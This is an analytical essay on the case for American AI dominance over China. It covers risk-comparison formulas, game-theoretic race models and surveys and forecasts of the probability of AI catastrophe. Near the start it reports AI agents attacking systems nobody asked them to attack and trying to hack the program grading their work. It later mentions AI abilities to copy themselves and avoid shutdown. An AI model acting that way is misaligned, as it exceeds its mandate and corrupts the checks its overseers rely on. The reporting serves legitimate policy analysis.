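# Risk estimates in arguments for AI hegemony: who supplies them, how uncertain they are, and what can rest on them

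## What the case for AI hegemony claims

AI hegemony, or AI dominance, means a lead in advanced artificial intelligence large enough for one nation or bloc to set terms for the others. In practice the debate is about the United States and China. American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind. Both governments treat AI as a source of military and economic power. Many American officials, and some executives and writers, conclude that the United States and its allies should get well ahead of China and stay there.

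The case for AI hegemony is partly ordinary national ambition and partly a comparison of risks. Proponents argue that dominance by one side may be uncomfortable, but that the alternatives carry a higher chance of great-power war, rule by a rival, or an AI catastrophe (mass death or permanent loss of human control caused by misaligned AI).

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a recent example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same defect could do catastrophic harm.

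Racing means developing AI mainly to get there before competitors. The alternative, restraint, means limiting one's own pace or power, alone or by agreement with others. A country can combine the two, for example by using some of its lead to go slower.

### The argument in five steps

Stripped of its details, the case for hegemony has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Very powerful AI is near.
2. Whoever leads in it can dominate everyone else.
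3. A rival's lead would be far worse than one's own.
4. A close race makes all the competitors careless about safety.
5. Therefore one side should secure a large lead.

The first three premises are reasons to be ahead, but only the fourth is a reason to be far ahead. Advocates who accept the fourth can also answer the objection that racing toward a dangerous technology makes the danger worse. They can agree, and reply that the solution is to win by enough that nobody has to hurry.

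Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published on May 14, 2026, sets out the whole argument. The company sells AI models and competes with Chinese firms, so it has a commercial stake in the policies it recommends. The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls on advanced chips and stopped Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, which means using fraudulent accounts to collect their outputs and train imitations on them. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. In the other, the United States has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

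Anthropic expects "transformative" AI, which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data center, to arrive by 2028. In February 2025, it wrote that this might happen by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly happen by 2030. It reasons that models improve predictably with more computing power and that AI increasingly helps to build its successors. It also points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With that model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

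The second premise depends on several claims. The countries that build the best systems will shape the rules for their use. A government that controls a model with a new military ability, such as coordinating drone swarms, can deploy it within weeks. Advanced AI also speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in one technology spreads to the others. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had reached the level of Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first use of a tool that finds and combines software flaws without human help.

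For the third premise, Anthropic cites the Chinese Communist Party's record, above all in Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Authoritarian rule has always needed large numbers of human enforcers, and powerful AI may remove that need. In January, Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" in an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the same essay, he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. The risk from companies matters for the third premise because a handful of them would in practice hold any American lead.

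The fourth premise is that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or nearly so, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic supports this with safety data. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models.

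These figures show that Chinese developers took fewer precautions than American ones at a given moment, which supports the third premise. They do not show that any developer takes fewer precautions as the gap narrows, and the events of summer 2026 make that link look even weaker. OpenAI's swarm got loose while American companies were ahead of China, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies also race one another, and a lead over China does not change that. Amodei concedes this in his September proposals, where the second of three steps is for companies within democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.

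### Talks with China and a race without a finish line

Anthropic wants the United States to win, but it also supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts, and says their prospects are best when the United States has a large lead in capability. It reasons that a country far ahead has more leverage because it has more to offer and more to withhold. One could as easily expect a large lead to hurt the talks, since a government that sees itself falling permanently behind may find little reason to accept limits that would keep it there. Anthropic does not weigh this possibility.

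The company also denies that the contest has a finish line "after which one side will conclusively secure victory", and expects an ongoing struggle for advantage. This is a concession, because the leader would then have to defend a lead of 12 to 24 months year after year. It is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same text, in which Anthropic hopes to "lock in" the lead and describes a cycle where more computing power yields better algorithms, which yield a more durable lead. If the advantage does reinforce itself, a long lead becomes hard to distinguish from a permanent one.

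Amodei has since moved toward restraint, within limits. In September he called for slower progress, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and still wants the export controls. The writer Stefan Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), reads him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. On this view a lead gives them time to be cautious, but someone has to build that lead first, and Amodei grants in the November essay that being ahead also accelerates the field.

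### Which premises carry a number

Anthropic gives many figures for the inputs to AI. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It cites another estimate that tighter controls would leave America with roughly 11 times the computing power of China's AI sector. Tarun Chhabra, who argued for stricter controls when he testified to the Senate for the company in December 2025, called chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in the gap (Chhabra 2025). So the first premise includes a date, the conclusion includes a number, the 12 to 24 months, and there is quantitative evidence that the policy could produce something like it.

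The estimate of the present lead is vaguer. Anthropic puts it at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. In the 2028 scenario it warns about, China is "only a few months" behind. By Anthropic's own estimates, then, the neck-and-neck race it fears is not far from the situation at the time of writing.

Anthropic gives no probabilities for its premises about consequences. It does not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, either with a large American lead or in a close race. Nor does it estimate the chance that a leading China would come to dominate other countries, or the chance of war under either scenario. It says only that under authoritarian leadership the transition is "less likely to go well", and that the prospect of such leadership is "among the greatest threats". Yet the recommendation depends on these probabilities, because the case for it is that one course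 is less dangerous than another.

Amodei offers a partial reply in the November essay. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of the probability of doom. But the case for hegemony is a claim about how each strategy changes the risk, so it still needs estimates of those changes.

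*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, goes further and treats the company's position as religious dogma, "an unfounded confidence in asserted opinions". This is unfair to Anthropic's claims about chips, for which it offers evidence that others can check. The criticism fits better where Anthropic moves from claims about who has more computing power to claims about what will happen to the world as a result.

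### What American officials have said

Officials make the case more briefly, and most rely on the second and third premises. In January 2025 Vice President Kamala Harris called it imperative that the United States "remain the global leader on AI", in the *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025). Six months later the Trump administration raised the aim. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by the president that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's introduction, which researchers at the think tank CNAS annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), describes a race for global dominance and likens it to the space race, which had a finish line. It states that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

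Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, recalled in his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried to move the AI conversation "from safety to opportunity". In July, Kratsios told a House committee that America's technological dominance "cannot be taken for granted", according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reported support for staying ahead from both parties at a congressional hearing in June.

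When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that losing the edge to China would be a national security threat, though he accepted the need for some guardrails. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports both remarks. Trump also suggested that winning would itself help with the technology's risks, which is the closest he came to Anthropic's fourth premise, but he did not explain how.

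The administration has gone back and forth on cooperating with China. In May, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" (Salvador, 2026, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*). In September, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also obtained a voluntary safety accord from six American companies, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes as formalized self-regulation. By October 2, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

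### A lead, dominance and complete control

These speakers do not all want the same thing. Harris and Johnson asked for a lead, which means being ahead by any margin. The Action Plan's stated goal is dominance. Anthropic mostly writes of a "commanding lead", but this amounts to hegemony, because it wants a lead large enough to set the rules for AI and to obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states.

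A decisive strategic advantage is stronger still, because it means a technological or other lead sufficient to take complete control over all rivals. None of the statements above includes this goal. Trump's "unchallenged" comes closest in tone, but the measures in the plan concern exports, standards, alliances and chip controls. Anthropic's denial of a finish line suggests it does not have this goal, since complete control over all rivals would be a finish line. Critics who accuse Trump or Anthropic of seeking world conquest are attributing to them a goal that neither has stated.

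A claim close to the strongest one does appear, but only about China. Amodei wrote in September that if China led, its projects would risk misalignment, and that even if they avoided it they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who quotes the passage, objects that drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and that Amodei never says how large a lead would produce this result or in which capabilities. The same objection applies to an American lead. If a modest Chinese lead would bring military domination, an American lead of 12 to 24 months should bring it too, and Beijing has reason to fear what Anthropic recommends. If an American lead of that size would bring only bargaining power, a Chinese one is less dangerous than Amodei suggests, unless China would use the same advantage very differently.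 Advocates may well believe that it would, but that is a judgement about intentions and needs separate evidence.

The case therefore depends on quantities that its best-known statements leave out. Other people have tried to estimate some of them with surveys, forecasts and models. How good are those estimates, and can anyone trust their sources, many of whom gain if others believe them? If the answers are discouraging, a government still has to choose between racing and restraint under what decision theorists call deep uncertainty, where the evidence does not single out one probability for an outcome. How should it choose?

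## How risk estimates decide the argument

The case for hegemony rests on comparing two strategies, dominance (D) and restraint (R). Each leaves some chance of four bad outcomes: an AI catastrophe, a great-power war, domination by a rival, and domination by one's own side. The last is included because a country or company that can set terms for everyone else may abuse that position, abroad or at home.

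Let $m$, $w$, $r$ and $h$ stand for the probabilities of these four outcomes, in that order, and let $L$ stand for the loss that each would bring. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up the results gives a strategy's expected loss, which is its expected value with the sign reversed. Dominance has the lower expected loss when

$$(m_R - m_D)L_m + (w_R - w_D)L_w + (r_R - r_D)L_r > (h_D - h_R)L_h$$

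The left side is the harm that dominance avoids if it makes catastrophe, war and a rival's rule less likely. The right side is the harm from a greater chance that one's own side ends up ruling the others. Each bracket contains a risk difference, which is how much the choice of strategy changes the probability of an outcome.

D and R are strategies, not results. A country that tries for dominance can fail, and the attempt may frighten its rival into war. The probabilities under D therefore have to cover the attempt and its possible failure as well as success.

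### A worked example

The numbers in this table are pure invention. They only show how the formula behaves.

| Outcome | Loss | Probability under restraint | Probability under dominance | Saved by dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 100 | 15% | 10% | 5.0 |
| Great-power war | 30 | 10% | 8% | 0.6 |
| Domination by a rival | 40 | 20% | 5% | 6.0 |
| Domination by one's own side | 20 | 5% | 60% | −11.0 |

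Expected loss is 27.0 under restraint and 26.4 under dominance, so dominance is better by 0.6. Small changes in the estimates can reverse this result. If the chance of catastrophe under dominance is 13% rather than 10%, dominance still reduces that risk, but its expected loss is now 2.4 higher than that of restraint. If instead the chance of war under dominance is 12% rather than 8%, its expected loss is 0.6 higher.

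Changing the losses can matter even more. A purely national view might count domination by one's own side as no loss, which sets $L_h$ to zero and puts dominance ahead by 11.6. Forecasting can't determine whether zero is right, because that depends on whose losses count. Even for a nationalist, zero looks too low, since the few companies that would hold an American lead could also use it against Americans.

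An estimate's break-even value is the value at which the two strategies come out equal. In the original example, the break-even chance of catastrophe under dominance is 10.6%. Anyone who recommends dominance on these numbers has to believe that the true chance is lower, and nobody can tell a 10% chance of an unprecedented event from an 11% one. With $L_h$ at zero, the break-even value rises to 21.6%, which is above the 15% chance of catastrophe under restraint. So a government that does not mind ruling others could favor dominance while believing that dominance makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

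Break-even analysis helps because it requires knowing only whether the true value is above or below a threshold. If the plausible estimates are all well above the threshold, or all well below it, the uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion.

### Levels and differences

A high probability of disaster does not settle the argument by itself. If catastrophe had a 30% chance under restraint and a 25% chance under dominance, instead of 15% and 10%, the world would be much more dangerous, but dominance would still win by 0.6 because the difference would still be five percentage points. If the chance were 30% under both strategies, dominance would lose by 4.4. The probability under restraint does limit how much dominance can help, since no strategy can remove more risk than there is. If that probability were only 2%, dominance could gain at most 2 units by reducing it, less than the 4.4 needed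 to match restraint in the example.

People disagree about the signs of these differences as well as their sizes. Anthropic expects a large American lead to make carelessness and authoritarian domination less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing increases the risks of being overtaken by a rival, of war, and of humans losing control of AI. If all three claims are right, every bracket on the left side of the formula is negative, and dominance comes out worse however terrible one thinks a rival's rule would be.

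Part of this disagreement is about timing. Anthropic's argument mostly concerns the period after the lead exists, while Rendall and colleagues describe the race to get there. An estimate of $m_D$ has to include both periods, and the danger of the race could cancel the benefit of having a careful leader.

The formula also adds up the outcomes as if they were separate, although a war could lead to a rival's domination, and nobody would live under a rival's rule after human extinction. It compares only two strategies, dominance and restraint. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a third, in which the United States makes itself more resilient and develops defenses against whatever its adversaries build, without trying to win or to slow the technology down. Dominance could be better than restraint but worse than this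 third strategy.

### What the rival does in return

Whether China races depends partly on whether the United States does, so the probabilities under each strategy have to account for China's reaction. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes that reaction explicit.

Many advocates of racing describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the dominant strategy in that game, meaning that each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. A mutual promise to stop is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it.

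Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the race is instead a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In this game, each side would rather hold back if it knew the other would too, and it races only because it fears the other will. An agreement can then last if each side can check on the other.

Very little has to change to turn one game into the other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) does it in three steps, changing one payoff at a time. The table shows one side's payoffs, and higher is better.

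| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The other side races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the initial game, a side gets 4 by racing if its rival holds back, and 3 if both hold back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for it either way, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that a mutual race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and lower the payoff for it from 2 to 1. Next they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring a decisive strategic advantage.

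After both changes, racing still never leaves a side worse off than holding back. The game becomes a stag hunt only at the last step, which raises the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5 on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks of AI and that cooperation may make war less likely. That step would have been enough on its own, since 5 exceeds the original 4.

An advocate of dominance can likewise change the numbers. Someone who expects China to cheat can set the value of joint restraint back to 2.5, which restores the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to rely much on the numbers beyond their order. But the two sides disagree about that order, so the conclusion depends on the arguments for each change.

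They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the case that worries advocates of dominance most.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted in August 2026, replaces arbitrary payoffs with a break-even probability. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes sense only for people who put the chance of doom "well north of 50%". The essay assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), and that a side that builds it alone gets either victory or doom.

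If doom is $k$ times as bad as victory is good, building alone stops being worthwhile once the probability of doom exceeds $1/(1+k)$. Ash's 50% threshold is correct if doom is as bad as victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

This is a good answer to Ash, but much of it depends on the assumption that nothing happens if neither side builds. A leader who expects decline or death without superintelligence would assign waiting a negative value and accept more risk. One commenter also objected that victory might be as good as doom is bad, if the winner gains control of the resources of the whole future. That would bring the figure back to 50%.

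A country that is thinking of cheating on an agreement also has to consider whether it would win. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, who study chips that could prove how their owners use them, include this. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at zero. Cheating then fails to pay when

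$$U \times (1 - P) \times q < 1$$

where $U$ is the value of winning, $P$ the probability of catastrophe in the race that follows, and $q$ the chance that the first to cheat wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%, a cheat needs at least a 74% chance of victory. If winning is worth 2, the figure drops to 56%, hardly better than a coin toss.

Aarne and Petrie concede that the result is sensitive to $U$, and that real states would probably prefer conquest by other people to destruction by AI. The strength of that preference greatly affects the result.

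### The Leuven model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make that distance their main variable. Most of the seven work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. In their model a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause, and five quantities determine the result:

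- $\Delta$ is the capability gap between the two. It is zero if they are equal.
- $W$ is the winner's advantage. A country that loses safely gets $1 - W$, so at $W = 1$ it gets nothing.
- $C$ is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, in units where a safe win is worth 1.
- $\sigma$ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability guarantees victory.
- $s$ is the level of safety, the probability that the winner avoids catastrophe. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

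The expected utility of country $i$, facing country $j$, is

$$EU_i = P(i \text{ wins})\,[s_i - (1 - s_i)C] + P(i \text{ loses})\,[s_j(1 - W) - (1 - s_j)C]$$

If country $i$ wins, it gets 1 with probability $s_i$ and otherwise suffers $C$. If it loses, it gets the consolation prize with probability $s_j$, the rival's level of care, and otherwise shares in the catastrophe. Only the winner's precautions therefore affect the risk of catastrophe. But a country that pauses while its rival races is less likely to win, because the rival gets a boost of $B = (1-s)/\sigma$.

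For two equal countries with $\sigma = 0.1$, $B = 1.5$. If both do the same thing, each wins half the time. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82% and the other's falls to 18%.

Now suppose that the rival pauses. The frontrunner (in name only, since the two are equal) can pause as well, which lowers its chance of winning by 32 points. In return it removes a 12.3% risk of catastrophe, which is 15% of the 82% of cases in which it would have won by racing. The pause is worthwhile when

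$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1 - e^{-B})\,P_{lose} - 1$$

where $P_{lose}$ is the frontrunner's chance of losing if both make the same choice, here 0.5. With $W = 1$ the threshold is about 1.59, so catastrophe must cost at least 1.59 times as much as a safe win is worth. With $W = 0.5$ it is only about 0.29, because a loser who keeps half the prize has less to fear from losing.

If the rival races, the threshold at $W = 1$ rises sharply to about 8.9. Pausing still lowers the country's chance of winning by 32 points, but it now reduces the risk of catastrophe much less. The risk falls only 2.7 points, from 15% when both race to 12.3% when one pauses, because the other probably wins anyway.

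The two thresholds separate three of the model's four "worlds". For equal countries and $W = 1$, the countries are in Preemption when $C$ is below 1.59, and both race. Between 1.59 and 8.9 they are in Trust, the stag hunt, where each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever it expects the other to do. The fourth world, Subversion, requires one country to be ahead. The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

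Subversion is the most relevant to hegemony. Suppose $C$ is 2 and the frontrunner is far enough ahead ($\Delta = 0.2$) to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. Its threshold for pausing against a racing rival falls from 8.9 to 1.35, which is below $C$, so it pauses. The laggard races, because otherwise it will almost certainly lose. The total risk of catastrophe is 5.7%. Two equal countries with the same $C$ would face a risk of 15% if they raced and zero if they trusted each other enough to pause.

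A model by critics of racing partly supports Anthropic's fourth premise. In the model, a big lead lets the leader be careful and rules out the worst case, but it also rules out the best case because the laggard no longer has a reason to join the pause. That counts against Anthropic's hope that talks with China will go best when America is far ahead.

A serious weakness of the model is that it assigns no risk of catastrophe to a country that pauses and still wins. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys that asked AI researchers how likely disaster is, but the model uses it as the whole difference in risk between racing and pausing. If a country that paused and won still caused a catastrophe 10% of the time, and racing gave the same boost, the first threshold would be about 6.0 instead of 1.59, and a mutual pause would be much harder to justify.

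The model also leaves out war and treats a country's own supremacy as pure gain. It covers only two of the four terms in the comparison formula: AI catastrophe and domination by a rival.

Roussel and colleagues add that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, at least up to 2025, but it does not give a value for $C$, so it cannot show which of the four worlds the United States and China are in.

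### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, built a simpler model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two equal countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets $A$ and the other gets $B$ (a payoff here, not Roussel's boost). If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance $x$, less than one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, each country loses $c$ because of the added danger.

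Despite the title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If the loss from the danger is larger than that gain, the game becomes a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

In either game, a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too, whatever the value of $c$, because both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates, and the harm does not grow when the second does too. In the Leuven model, however, holding back against a rival that accelerates lowers the risk by 2.7 points, so a bad enough catastrophe can justify it.

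Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral". It doesn't assume particular sizes for the prize or the danger, but its fixed cost builds in an assumption about how one country's restraint affects the danger. They list the fixed cost among the model's limitations, but that assumption determines in advance what to do about a rival that will race anyway.

A second version of the model lets the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. This bears on the first premise of the case for hegemony, that very powerful AI is near. The closer AGI is, the more the final prize and danger outweigh the ordinary profits of each round. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for racing only for someone who has already decided that the prize outweighs the danger, and they strengthen the case for holding back if the danger is larger.

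A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds a similar switch. In its initial game, the United States and China sabotage each other. Conditions for cooperation appear only once the model includes accumulating dangers such as misalignment and misuse.

### Consistency and measurement

One recent model does produce risk differences. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan simulates a leader and a follower six months behind. The probability of catastrophe in the model is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. Pausing alone lowers the risk by 51 percentage points here, compared with 2.7 for equal countries in the Leuven model. In Gan's scenario, the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower needs 12 months to catch up,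 which the leader can spend on safety research.

In Gan's scenario, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7% or leaves it at 79%, depending on one assumption about when the danger ends. Gan states that these numbers are not estimates, and they vary too much with that assumption to be used as estimates.

Defenders of such models can reply that the models were never meant as measurements. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of their work from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the researchers write that they do not predict a pause. They claim only that it is a logical mistake to dismiss one as necessarily against a state's interest. The models support that claim, and a test of consistency can be demanding.

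Someone might believe that racing carries a 15% risk, that an AI catastrophe would be four times as bad as a safe win is good, and that America should race whatever China does. In the Leuven model, these beliefs conflict if the two countries are equal, because racing is then America's better choice only if China races. The person can dispute one of the model's assumptions or argue that China will race anyway. The second reply makes the case for dominance depend on a prediction about China, which evidence can support or undermine. Rendall and colleagues, for example, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

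Advocates of restraint face the same test. To recommend that America stop even if China does not, they must believe that catastrophe is about nine times as bad as victory is good, or that America's lead is long enough for a unilateral stop to work. Either position can be consistent and still be wrong, because the 15% estimate it starts from may be wrong.

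## Where the probabilities of AI catastrophe come from

Roussel and colleagues set the 15% risk in the Leuven model by their own judgement of survey results. They relied mainly on a survey in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They also cite an earlier survey whose respondents gave a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. The 38% to 51% is a share of researchers rather than a probability of catastrophe, and the 31% includes outcomes much milder than catastrophe.

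Most published figures come from surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments, arguments broken into steps with a probability for each, or the stated opinions of prominent people. These figures range from about 0.1% to 50%.

### Surveys

The largest survey on AI risk dates from autumn 2023, before most of the AI systems in use today existed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading venues, 15% of those contacted. Different groups of respondents answered three versions of a question about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

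| What would cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability should be no higher than the first, yet its median was twice as high. People favor round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median a long way. The means were closer together. Respondents also disagreed widely. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to three times the median.

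Wording had larger effects elsewhere. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. They also cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included the odds of other unlikely events, a drop that would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 15 million. The effect may be weaker among AI researchers, who have more practice with numbers, but even a much weaker effect could greatly change a 5% estimate.

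The estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer in the 40–60% band to a close variant of the first question. People who go to hear about AI risk aren't typical, but AI researchers aren't ideal judges either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them had encountered few of the core ideas in AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Learning about the danger may make people worry, or people who are already worried may choose to learn about it.

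Risk estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years. On average, they gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no new precautions. The study defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that killed no one could qualify if the losses were large enough.

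The press omitted this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions". Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasters in earlier tournaments, where a catastrophe required some 800 million deaths, estimated only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of one by 2030.

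*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, most of them current or former US officials, conducted between April and July. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. But only a quarter of them put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. Most of them apparently think that AI could escape human control without causing a global disaster.

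### Forecasting tournaments

Tournament organizers try to improve on surveys by recruiting people with a record of accurate predictions, asking for their reasoning and paying for good performance. The largest tournament on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together experts and "superforecasters", who had proved accurate on questions looking no more than two years ahead.

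Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, reports that the 89 experts gave a median estimate of 12% for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the 80 superforecasters gave a median of 2.13%. Months of argument changed few minds, although participants could earn money by persuading others. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of each estimate may reflect a general outlook that has little to do with AI.

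A follow-up in April and May 2023 examined the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI risk and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or the collapse of civilization. The worried group's median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

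Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Short-term predictions don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to a leading question like this one to close about 5% of the gap.

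The two groups disagreed mostly because they started from different assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species after more intelligent ones arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, with the skeptics giving a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the worried group 40%.

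Nobody can score these forecasts in time to use them. Most of the dates are decades away, and after an extinction nobody would be left to do the scoring. Even a catastrophe that people survived would be a single event. If one forecaster says 1%, another says 10%, and nothing happens, that is little evidence for either forecast over the other. The world won't go through thirty separate transitions to very powerful AI, but thirty independent and comparable episodes without a disaster would count heavily against the 10% forecast. The chance of such a run is about 4% if the risk is 10% each time, and 74% if it is 1%.

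The Forecasting Research Institute has tried using short-term accuracy as a substitute. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On average, the experts had given a 24.6% chance to the results AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had put the chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 at 2.3%.

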